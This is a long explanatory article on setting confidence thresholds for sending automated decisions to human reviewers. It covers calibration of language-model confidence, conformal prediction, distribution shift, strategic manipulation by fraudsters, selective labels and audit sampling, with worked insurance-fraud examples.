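Suppose a model gets 40 of a group's 100 cases right and 60 wrong. Raising the confidence threshold sends 30 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones to people. Of the 35 cases still automated, 25 are wrong, so the model's accuracy on the cases it handles falls from 40% to 29%. But the software now makes 25 mistakes in this group instead of 60, so the group may still be better off if reviewers judge the other 65 cases well. Jones and colleagues studied only accuracy on the automated cases.

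The researchers also trained models to do better on whichever group had the worst results. With these models, a higher confidence threshold improved accuracy for the worst groups too, though small gaps remained in two collections. The method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, which an insurer may not have recorded.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

A fraud model has to divide its confidence between "fraud" and "honest" even when a claim is unlike any in its training data. Many models become more confident the further a case lies from the boundary between the two answers. If claims on older policies were usually honest in the training data, a claim on a 60-year-old policy might get a very low fraud score, even though the data contained no policies that old and the claimant might be using a dead customer's identity.

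Alves and Vermeersch tested their classifier on six sets of questions it hadn't been trained on. The language model got 65% of these right, down from 81%. The classifier still ranked answers fairly well, with AUROC falling from 0.88 to 0.83. But a threshold that had given 95% accuracy on familiar questions gave only 88% on these. Even with a new threshold chosen for these questions, coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%. None of the other scores gave coverage above 0.4%.

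Stated confidence can be much further off on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. Its average estimate was 62%, and it succeeded on about 10%. Some of the gap may come from how it chose the problems, because selecting for high estimates tends to favor overestimates.

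### Scores from language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each. Averaging these probabilities gives a confidence score, but the score partly measures how predictable the wording is, so a correct answer in unusual words can score low. The score also depends on which tokens are averaged. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the answer's tokens alone, and 0.64 when averaged over the whole output, which included formatting and a longer explanation.

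How well token probabilities identify mistakes also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models and recalculated the token probabilities after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.57 when a bare question came before the answer and 0.76 with the prompt that had originally produced it. The models' stated confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.70, so either kind of score could appear better, depending on the prompt.

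Sun, Sun and Geng could get token probabilities from only two of the nine models they tested for *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026). But any model can state its confidence as a number, and sometimes these numbers identify mistakes well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash. These figures are rough because the test had only 99 trivia questions and neither model got more than nine wrong.

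Larger tests found big differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were right. Nearly all its answers had at least 90% confidence, so a 90% threshold would have sent almost none of its mistakes to human review.

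Stated confidence may offer few thresholds to choose from, even when it ranks cases well. When Sun and colleagues tested their nine models on three yes-or-no tasks, the scores typically took only six distinct values, and 58% of cases shared the most common one. An insurer using such a score would have to automate all or none of the cases that share a value. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests. The scores also depend on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answers the same, between 4% and 9% of the answers moved from one side of a 0.8 threshold to the other.

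An organisation can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed coursework in which 53 participants collected 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the entries. That answer was wrong in 48% of those entries.

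GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes on such questions, but repeating the question has the same weakness with them. Repetition catches answers that vary by chance, but it misses errors the model learned in training, because those come back every time. Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times and found an AUROC of only 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. DeepSeek repeated its wrong answer all three times for four of its nine mistakes, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. Asking a different company's model may not help much. In a smaller check, Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

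Combining several signals can give better results but requires more computation or labelled data. Sun and colleagues asked ten narrower questions about each case and trained a formula to combine the replies. The typical number of distinct scores rose from six to 228, but ranking improved in only four of 25 comparisons, and each case needed ten requests. The second model that Bachar and colleagues trained for content moderation uses token probabilities along with signs of why a case is uncertain, such as ambiguous content. Like Alves and Vermeersch's classifier, it needs cases with known answers.

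### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer and its score with a set of answers that are still plausible. For an insurer choosing between "fraud" and "honest", it works as follows:

1. Collect claims with known answers that the model didn't train on.
2. For each claim, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true answer from 1. A high result means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
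3. Choose an error allowance, such as 10%, and find the cut-off that about 90% of these results don't exceed.
4. For a new claim, subtract the probability of each possible answer from 1, and keep the answers with results at or below the cut-off.
5. If exactly one answer remains, let the software act on it. If both remain, or neither does, send the claim to a person.

With a cut-off of 0.6, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.4 to stay in the set. If a claim has a fraud probability of 0.1, only "honest" stays in the set and the claim goes through automatically. At a fraud probability of 0.5, both answers stay and the claim goes to a handler.

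If new claims come from the same population as the old ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer. But this figure covers every claim, including those sent to people. Suppose half of all claims go to people because their sets contain both answers. Those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors fall in the automated half, where the machine could get up to 20% of claims wrong.

A single cut-off can also fail on rare cases. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, the sets could leave out "fraud" for every fraudulent claim and still be right 99% of the time. Calculating one cut-off from known frauds and another from known honest claims addresses this. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared the two approaches on 15 datasets, including card fraud, loan defaults and machine failures, using seven types of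 model and a target of 90%. On average, the sets contained the right answer for 30.5% of the rare cases with a single cut-off and 92.2% with separate cut-offs, but the share of cases going to people rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. Singh and colleagues also warn that estimates for separate cut-offs become unstable with fewer than 30 examples of the rare answer.

The financial benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a missed rare case at 10 and of a false alarm at 1. They report an average cost per case of 0.021 for a version designed to control costs, compared with 0.340 for a cost-based threshold with no human review. But that version sent 71.9% of cases to people, and the 0.021 appears to leave out the cost of those reviews. At 0.5 each, the reviews would add about 0.36 per case, making the method more expensive than no review. Singh and colleagues also give costs of 0.313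 with review and 0.510 without it when each review costs 0.5, a saving of 39%, but these figures don't match the first set.

### The evidence for and against routing by confidence

Routing by confidence works best when the cases are familiar and the score was trained for this purpose. In Alves and Vermeersch's main test, about 19 of every 100 answers were wrong. With the trained classifier set for 95% accuracy, 38 of every 100 answers would go to reviewers, including about 16 of the 19 mistakes, compared with about seven if the 38 were chosen at random.

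Raising the threshold to catch the other three requires much more human review. At 97% accuracy, reviewers would have to check 24 more answers out of every 100 to find about two more mistakes. On the unfamiliar questions, they would have to check 79 of every 100 just to keep the automated answers 95% accurate.

The main argument against relying on confidence is that the remaining mistakes are not spread evenly. They can be concentrated among patients without a chest tube, or in a type of fraud that the model has never seen, and their confidence scores may be as high as those of correct answers. An organisation can look for these concentrations by drawing a separate risk-coverage curve for each group and type of case it knows about. It also has to check a random sample of the automated cases to find mistakes in types it hasn't thought of.

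## How thresholds fail when cases change or people adapt

An organisation sets its threshold using past cases and applies it to new ones. If the new cases differ, the software may settle many that people should review, even though the scores look normal.

### Three kinds of change

The mix of cases can change, which researchers call covariate shift. Suppose 0.1% of the bicycle claims that an insurer pays automatically are fraudulent, and 1% of the phone claims are. If phones grow from a tenth of these claims to half, the overall fraud rate rises from 0.19% to 0.55%. If the scores stay accurate for both kinds of claim, a threshold based on the cost of each error still works, but one meant to keep the average fraud rate below 0.25% does not. The damage is worse if the model judges the new kind of case badly, as in Alves and Vermeersch's test on unfamiliar questions.

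Prevalence can change too (label shift). If fraud becomes three times as common, frauds and honest claims may each look the same as before, but any given claim is now more likely to be fraudulent. A model trained at the old prevalence will give scores that are too low.

The third possibility is concept drift, a change in how cases that look the same to the model should be classified. A harmless phrase may become a slur, or fraudsters may start to file small theft claims with forged receipts because insurers pay such small claims at once. The model scores small theft claims as it did before, although many more of them are now fraudulent.

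Upgrading a model can also change the scores it gives to the same cases. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so policies that rely on the model's scores may need recalibration. A platform that deletes posts scored above 0.90 might delete more or fewer after an upgrade, even if it keeps the same threshold.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

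Of the three, a change in prevalence is the easiest to correct. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how a probability should change with it. The result is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is fraudulent divided by the chance that it is honest:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

If fraud rises from 1% of claims to 3%, the prevalence odds rise from 1/99 to 3/97, a factor of about 3.06. A claim scored 0.5% has odds of 5/995, or about 0.0050. Multiplying those odds by 3.06 gives 0.0154, a probability of about 1.5%.

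In the earlier cost example with fallible reviewers, the insurer should review claims with a fraud probability of about 1.2% or more. This claim's actual fraud probability is now above that threshold, but its score is still 0.5%, so the system pays it without review. The insurer could correct every score, or keep the scores and lower the review threshold to about 0.4%.

When fraud becomes rarer, the harm falls on honest customers instead. That insurer automatically refuses claims scored above 30.5%. If fraud fell from 1% of claims to a third of 1%, a claim scored 31% would have a true fraud probability of about 13%, so about 87 of every 100 such claims the insurer refused would be honest.

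The formula assumes that frauds still look like the old frauds and honest claims still look like the old honest ones. If the rise to 3% comes from a new type of fraud, the correction multiplies every claim's odds of fraud by the same factor, which is too much for most claims and too little for the new type.

The insurer also has to find out the new prevalence. One of the oldest methods works backwards from the number of flagged claims. The insurer receives 100,000 claims a month, and its model flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, so it should expect 5,850 flags when 1% of claims are fraudulent and 7,550 when 3% are. But it would also get 7,550 flags at the old prevalence of 1% if the model began to flag 6.7% of honest claims, perhaps because of a new claim form. Reviewers could tell the difference, since about 36% of flagged claims would be fraudulent if prevalence had risen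 to 3%, and about 12% if the model were flagging more honest claims.

Saerens and colleagues published another method in 2002 that uses all the scores. As *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) explains, it starts from the old prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate and repeats until the estimate settles. It needs well-calibrated scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method that needs less strict calibration. It counts the model's most confident answers first and then works down to the least confident. The new method beat the older one on two image datasets, each with ten categories. It may work less well for fraud, because it counts only the most likely answer for each case and many frauds score below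 50%.

### People who adapt to the threshold

Some people change their cases on purpose. Fraudsters can learn something about where the cut-off lies from each payment that goes through or fails. They can also split a large payment into several small ones, each under a limit such as the $1,000 in the Stripe rule described earlier. People who post banned material alter the spelling or the picture so that other users still recognise it but the model gives it a low score.

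Routing gives fraudsters a reason to submit claims that score below the threshold, because nobody reviews those claims. The insurer's reviewers would see 1,800 more frauds a month if fraud of every kind tripled, but they would notice nothing if fraudsters sent 300 extra claims a month that all scored below the threshold.

Strategic classification is the theory of how people respond to a scoring rule, and much of it follows a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) describes it as a game in which the organisation publishes its rule and people then change what the model sees if the gain exceeds the cost. If approval is worth $100 to an applicant and each extra point of score costs $20, anyone within five points of the cut-off will pay to reach it. The organisation can raise the cut-off by five points, but honest applicants who no longer qualify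 must then pay as well. The 2018 paper points out that privileged groups tend to be better able to respond.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and offered some of them up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants learned the formula, standard models performed 23% worse on average. The researchers had also paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. A model that took this difficulty into account performed only about 8% worse.

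Secrecy gave some protection. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that participants who couldn't see the formula often changed their habits in the wrong direction. In user studies for *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found that people misjudge how much each factor counts. They show that these mistakes can leave the organisation better or worse off than if everyone had responded rationally. But the Kenyan participants were ordinary phone users with a small reward at stake, and a professional fraudster can make many more attempts. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodically retraining the model sometimes worked poorly or never stabilised.

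The evidence from working fraud systems is less exact. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to investigate. It reports that fraudsters "poke" around for holes and that their orders then gather just below the line for investigation, but it illustrates this with a sketch and gives no measurements. The system combines several risk scores and updates the weight of each as it learns which orders were fraudulent, counting orders near the line more heavily. A chart shows lower fraud losses after the system was introduced, but gives no amounts. In a synthetic test, one score was good and the other useless until they switched roles partway through. The system recovered, while a fixed combination of the scores did not.

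FraudFox's threshold also depends on the price of the order. If an investigation costs $10, annoying an honest customer costs $20 and the profit margin is 10%, its formula passes a $50 order with a fraud probability of up to 50%, but a $500 order only up to about 15%. An organisation with a rule like this has to add up related orders, or a buyer could get a looser limit by splitting a purchase into smaller ones.

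### Monitoring without the right answers

Weekly checks of the model's accuracy can detect these changes only after a delay, because the right answers come late. Customers report card fraud days or weeks after the payment, and insurance fraud can take months or years to come to light. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested whether an organisation could detect changes in the meantime by monitoring the model's inputs and scores. He took about 590,000 real card transactions, introduced artificial changes and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. His monitor detected every change in the mix of transactions, but it never detected a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the inputs stayed the same. No monitor that watches only inputs and scores could have done so, because those data were unchanged. Fraudsters who imitate normal customers try to create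 this situation.

Even changes that do affect the scores can be too small for the usual alarms. Many financial companies use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each band of scores with the share in an earlier period:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Solozobov reports that companies typically treat a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. When fraud triples at the insurer with 100,000 claims a month, the flagged share rises from 5.85% to 7.55%, but the index calculated from the flagged and unflagged shares is only about 0.005. Even if the model separated frauds from honest claims perfectly, the index would be only about 0.022. An insurer that relied on the 0.2 rule would therefore miss the tripling of fraud, although 1,700 extra flags in a month is far more than chance would produce.

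Making the alarm more sensitive causes more false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that ordinary shift detectors also react to harmless changes. Its method uses disagreement between models, and can provably detect a loss of accuracy under certain assumptions about how the cases have changed.

Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If confidence averages 98%, estimated accuracy is about 98%. This works only while the scores are calibrated, so it tends to overestimate accuracy after the correct decision for a given kind of case changes.

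A few human checks can considerably improve a model's estimate of the error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many labels from a model with a small number of true ones. Suppose a second model checks 10,000 automated decisions and finds errors in 1%. People also check 500 of them and find errors in 1.8%, while the second model found errors in 0.8% of the same 500. The second model therefore seems to underestimate the error rate by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 2%.

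### Fresh labels and random reviews

Once an organisation knows the correct answers for enough recent cases, it can recalibrate its scores with the same methods it used at the start. Recalibrating scores near a low threshold takes many cases. Among 200 claims scored 0.5%, an insurer should expect one fraud if the score is right and three if the true rate is 1.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 2,000 such claims, it should expect 10 frauds or 30, a much clearer difference. By the time the insurer has confirmed which claims were fraudulent, fraud may have changed again. Its newest answers also come mostly from claims that people reviewed, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent.

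An organisation can make its threshold harder to exploit by varying it at random. If the cut-off moves between 1% and 1.5%, a fraudster can no longer count on a score of 1.2% to avoid review, but a score of 0.9% still will. Sending some low-scoring cases to people at random removes that certainty but adds work. If the insurer reviewed 5% of the 94,150 claims it now pays without review, it would add about 4,700 reviews a month to the existing 5,850.

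Random review would reduce a fraudster's income only slightly. If reviewers catch 80% of frauds, a 5% chance of review stops a fraudulent claim 4% of the time, so a $500 fraud still brings in $480 on average. The attempt would stay profitable unless getting caught cost the fraudster at least $12,000. Random review also treats similar customers differently, since a few honest ones have to wait. It more reliably helps the insurer by providing right answers for claims that nobody would otherwise have checked.

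### Conformal methods for changing data

Several versions of conformal prediction relax the assumption that new cases come from the same population as old ones. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), one version handles a new mix of cases by giving more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common, provided the organisation knows how much more common they are. Others handle changes in prevalence. If the change could be of any kind, the organisation needs newly labelled cases.

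Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how cases change and adjusts after each result. Suppose an insurer accepts that 10% of its answer sets will be wrong, meaning that they leave out the true answer. After each wrong set, the method might lower its error allowance by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger and sends more claims to people. After each right one, it raises the allowance by 0.1 points. The allowance can't keep moving in one direction forever, so the decreases and increases must balance in the long run, which happens when one set in ten is wrong. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) proves that a rule of this kind meets its target on average for any sequence of cases, even if the system learns the results only for the options it selected.

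An average over time can hide a bad period, though. A system that is wrong 30% of the time for one month and never for the next two still averages 10%. The corrections also depend on prompt feedback. An insurer that takes 60 days to learn which claims were fraudulent will adjust to the fraud of two months ago. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds that choosing which cases to handle can break the usual guarantee, because the selected cases no longer resemble the ones used for calibration.

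The tests so far are encouraging but artificial. In a simulation for *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025), prevalence varied between 0 and 50%, and methods that used feedback kept the share of wrong selections at or below the 5% target. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) tested a system on photographs with altered brightness. The system's guarantee doesn't cover such changes, but errors stayed near the target because it labelled fewer photographs automatically, which in an organisation would leave more cases for people to handle.

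### A threshold that moves with the queue

Several of these defences send more cases to people when the model gets worse, and the people may already be busy. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study this conflict in a mathematical model. Cases arrive at random, and the software's reliability switches at random between a normal state and one or more degraded states, in which the same score carries a higher expected cost of error. To Chow's rule, Wang and Rachev add the cost of making other cases wait. They send a case to a person when

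expected cost of automating ≥ cost of a review + future cost of one more case in the queue

Suppose an insurer's reviewers make no mistakes, each review costs $10 and each missed fraud costs $2,000. With no queue, the insurer should review claims with a fraud score of 0.5% or more. If adding a case to the queue causes $30 of delay to others, a review costs $40 in total and the threshold rises to 2%. Now suppose the model degrades, so that claims are three times as likely to be fraudulent as their scores indicate. If the cost of delay stays at $30, the threshold should fall to about 0.7%. But the extra reviews will lengthen the queue. If that raises the cost of delay to $120, the threshold should be about 2.2%, higher than before the model degraded.

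Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold never falls as the queue grows. They also prove that it never rises when the model degrades, but only by assuming that, for every score including zero, degradation adds at least as much to the cost of errors as to the cost of congestion. In their simulation, automating a case scored zero costs nothing whether or not the model has degraded, so the assumption holds there only if degradation doesn't make queue space more valuable. The simulated threshold did fall when the model degraded, but this may not follow from the theorem.

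They also identify a point past which no policy works. In each state, a limit on losses from automated errors implies a minimum share of cases that people must review. If the long-run average workload exceeds what reviewers can handle, the organisation must either break its safety limit or let the queue grow without end. Suppose 10 cases arrive each minute and reviewers can handle six, but they must review five to stay within the limit when the model is normal and eight when it is degraded. If the model is degraded 20% of the time, the average is 5.6 cases a minute, and reviewers can clear the backlog between bad periods. If it is degraded more than a third of the time, the average exceeds six and no threshold will help. The organisation has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

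The simulation covers 10,000 minutes of content moderation, with 10 posts a minute and errors that cost twice as much in the degraded state.

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the queue and the model's reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Nearly all the savings came from adjusting to the queue. Adding adjustments for the model's reliability cut costs by only another 3.5% but nearly halved severe errors.

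The fixed threshold was probably poorly chosen. At the paper's costs, automating every post would cost about 64 a minute. If the table also shows costs per minute, the fixed policy, which cost 58, must have sent very few posts to people. By the same arithmetic, a fixed threshold of 0.30 would cost about 23, less than either adaptive policy. The paper also gives its five reviewers a total capacity of 7.5 posts a minute, although five people who each handle 1.2 posts a minute can handle only six.

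The work is theory and simulation, with no field data. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that managers always know when the model has degraded. The second assumption is hard to meet when fraudsters imitate honest customers, because the inputs may look normal until frauds are confirmed. Until then, the insurer will keep its normal threshold.

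## Errors in the cases no person checks

When a claims handler reviews a claim, the insurer gets a decision it can compare with the model's score. It gets no such decision for the 94,150 claims a month that its software pays without review. If reviewers recognise every fraud they see, they will confirm 900 a month. The model flagged all 900, because reviewers see only the claims it flags. The model therefore seems to catch 100% of frauds if the insurer counts only reviewed claims, but it actually catches 90%.

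Researchers call this condition selective labels, in which the true answer becomes known only for cases handled in a certain way. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart emergencies from electrocardiograms, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem in machine learning. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

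Retraining can make the blind spot permanent. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.01 to the small theft claims with forged receipts mentioned earlier. No reviewer sees them, so a model retrained on reviewed claims gets no examples of this fraud. If the insurer also trains on the claims it paid unseen and labels them honest, the new model will learn to score such claims as safe. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a child-protection hotline where outcomes are known only for the calls staff decide to investigate. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse when trained only on those calls, and the accuracy of a version of Madras and colleagues' learning-to-defer method fell especially sharply.

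### Wrong payments and wrong refusals

Some wrong payments come to light later. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). State auditors found the payments partly because some recipients had been in prison when they claimed.

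When an automated system wrongly blocks or declines something, there may be no evidence of the error. If a payment company blocks a card purchase, the purchase never happens, and nobody can discover whether the cardholder would have disputed it. If a bank declines a loan, nobody can discover whether the applicant would have repaid it. If an insurer refuses a claim for a stolen bicycle, the theft either happened or didn't, but usually only the customer has a reason to reopen the question.

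To learn what would have happened to blocked payments, a company has to let some through at random. This can be expensive. If it lets through 100 payments of $50, each with a 95% chance of fraud, it should expect to find about five honest payments and lose about $4,750 on the rest.

### Using differences between decision-makers

Some organisations can fill part of the gap without an experiment, because their staff already treat similar cases differently. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 60 miss a court date. To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, a researcher takes the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 200 the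 model rates riskiest. If 50 of the remaining 700 missed a court date, the model would have done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

Like Angelova and colleagues' bail study, the comparison relies on defendants being randomly assigned to judges. It can't show what would have happened to the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained, so it can't test a model that releases more than 90% of defendants.

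*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies the idea to training as well as testing. A case that has no known outcome under one decision-maker might have had one under another, and the paper analyses how much an organisation can learn from such differences. An insurer could use them to study the claims its handlers refuse, since some handlers pay more readily than others. These differences don't help with the claims its software pays, because a fixed threshold treats all claims with the same score alike, so no claim scored 0.01 is ever reviewed. Varying the threshold at random would allow a comparison, but only for scores within the range of variation.

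For the same reason, the usual statistical corrections may not work. They give extra weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases without them, and there may be no such cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, discuss why these corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They suggest using the experts' decision in place of the missing outcome where experts consistently agree. In the hotline simulations, a method of this kind did best in every scenario except the one designed to make it fail. However, it copies any mistake the experts share.

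### Bounds on the hidden error rate

An organisation can also calculate the lowest and highest figures consistent with what it knows. With no assumptions about the unseen claims, the insurer can say only that between 900 and 95,050 of its 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a range too wide to be useful. If it assumes that unseen claims are no more likely to be fraudulent than reviewed claims just above the threshold, of which 2% are fraudulent, then the unseen claims contain at most 1,883 frauds. This assumption is reasonable if the scores rank claims well, but it fails if fraudsters have learned how to get low scores.

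*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives a general method for calculating a range for a model's performance when unrecorded facts may affect both the decision and the outcome. The analyst sets limits on how strong those effects may be. Stricter limits give narrower ranges, so readers can see how much a conclusion depends on the limits chosen.

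Sometimes an analyst can reach a conclusion without any such limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of two groups. For some measures of accuracy and fairness, the known outcomes can be enough to show that an organisation's current rule is not among the best available. The researchers can then construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The result is theoretical, and applications to real data are still in development. It can show that a better rule exists, but the insurer would still not know how many fraudulent claims it had paid.

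### Checking a random sample

The most direct solution is an audit sample, in which people check automatically resolved cases drawn at random. Serious errors may be rare, however, so a small sample can miss them all. Of the insurer's 94,150 unseen payments, 100 are fraudulent, or about 0.106%. If handlers check 300 of the payments at random, the chance of finding no fraud is (1 − 0.00106)^300, or about 73%.

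The formula for the error-rate guarantee described earlier shows how little a clean result proves. With 95% confidence, it reduces to the rule of three:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean checks

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Random checks | Chance of missing all 100 frauds | Upper limit after a clean result | Unseen claims at that limit |
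|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 73% | 1% | About 940 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.3% | About 280 |
| 3,000 | 4% | 0.1% | About 94 |

The insurer would need about 3,000 checks that find no fraud to show that the fraud rate among its unseen claims is below 0.1%. It would probably find some, because the true rate is slightly higher and 3,000 checks should find about three frauds. If it found exactly three, its best estimate would be 94 frauds among the unseen claims, with a 95% range of about 20 to 275.

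These figures assume that handlers recognise every fraud. If they miss 20% of frauds, 3,000 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 0.125%. A sample that is large enough overall may also include few people from a group for whom the model works badly. If only 30 of the 3,000 claims come from customers writing in a second language, the error rate among them could be as high as 10% even when every check is clean.

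Checking 3,000 claims a month would add about half to the reviewers' current workload of 5,850. The insurer could spread the checks over a year, at 250 a month, but it would learn the average error rate for the year and might miss a recent rise.

### Checking risky cases more often

An insurer can get a better estimate from the same number of checks by sampling some claims more heavily. Suppose 80 of the 100 frauds are in the highest-scoring tenth of unseen claims (9,415 claims), and the other 20 are among the remaining 84,735. If the insurer samples 1,500 claims from each group, it should find about 13 frauds in the first and probably none in the second.

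It then has to reweight the results, counting each fraud as one divided by its claim's chance of selection. A fraud from the first group counts as about 6.3, and one from the second as about 56. Thirteen frauds in the first group and none in the second therefore give an estimate of 82. Without reweighting, 13 frauds in 3,000 checks would suggest about 408 frauds among all unseen claims, roughly four times too many.

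In this example, the weighted sample is about as precise as a plain random sample twice its size, but this gain depends on the scores being roughly right. The 1,500 clean checks in the low-scoring group are consistent with up to 170 frauds there, and finding one among those checks would raise the estimate from 82 to about 138. If the insurer stopped checking that group, it would never discover a new fraud that scores near zero.

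### Automation only where recent audits support it

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, turns audit results into a rule for when software may act alone. Reviewers handle every case by default. Software may approve the cases below a certain score only if

upper limit on the error rate + allowance for change ≤ highest acceptable error rate

The upper limit on the error rate comes from random audits. The allowance for change since those audits is the most the organisation thinks the error rate could rise per period, multiplied by the average age of the audit results. Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because old answers and current scores are compatible with any error rate among today's unchecked cases.

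When the audits find no errors, the number of checks needed is

ln δ ÷ ln(1 − (highest acceptable rate − allowance))

where δ is the accepted chance of wrongly allowing automation. Suppose an insurer will accept a 0.2% error rate and a δ of 5%. With fresh results, it needs about 1,500 clean checks. If the results are two months old and the rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a month, it needs about 3,000. At four months, no number of checks is enough, and the claims go back to reviewers. Deng's full method needs more checks than this, because it divides δ among all the thresholds and periods it tests.

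Deng tested the rule on three public datasets, with simulated audits. On the first test day for a set of online payments, the rule used 6,643 audited payments, of which 85 were fraudulent. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.91%, just under the 2% that the rule allowed. With no allowance for change, software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and people decided the other 490. People also audited 308 of the automatic approvals, so they reviewed 24% of the payments in all. Of the payments software approved, 41, or about 1.5%, were later found to be fraudulent.

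More auditing first reduced the total human work on these payments and then increased it. People handled 27% of payments when the audit rate was 5%, 23% when it was 10% and 38% when it was 30%. Audits provided the evidence needed to automate payments, but they also took up reviewers' time.

The results depended heavily on the allowance. When Deng assumed that the error rate could rise each day by a fortieth of the acceptable rate, automation of the online payments fell from 84% to 5%. But setting the allowance too low is dangerous. In another simulation, a rule that used an allowance of zero when the true one was positive approved unsafe automation in up to 99.96% of trials. Deng tried to estimate the right allowance from past audits but found the records too sparse.

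The extra caution may not have prevented any losses in these tests. A simpler rule, which set its thresholds from earlier audits and made no allowance for change, also kept average errors within the limits on all three datasets, and it automated more cases than Deng's rule on two of them. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, regardless of size. Among the card payments that software approved in one dataset, the share of money lost to fraud was about three times the share of payments that were fraudulent.

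### Testing just below the threshold

An organisation can also check cases that scored just below the threshold for review. Suppose an insurer reviews claims with a fraud score of 1.2% or more. It could send handlers 1,000 random claims scored between 1.0% and 1.2%, and should expect about 11 to be fraudulent. If the handlers find 30, the scores in this band are too low and the insurer should lower its threshold. This test is particularly useful when an organisation has set its threshold according to staffing, as U.S. Bank did when it capped its money-laundering alerts.

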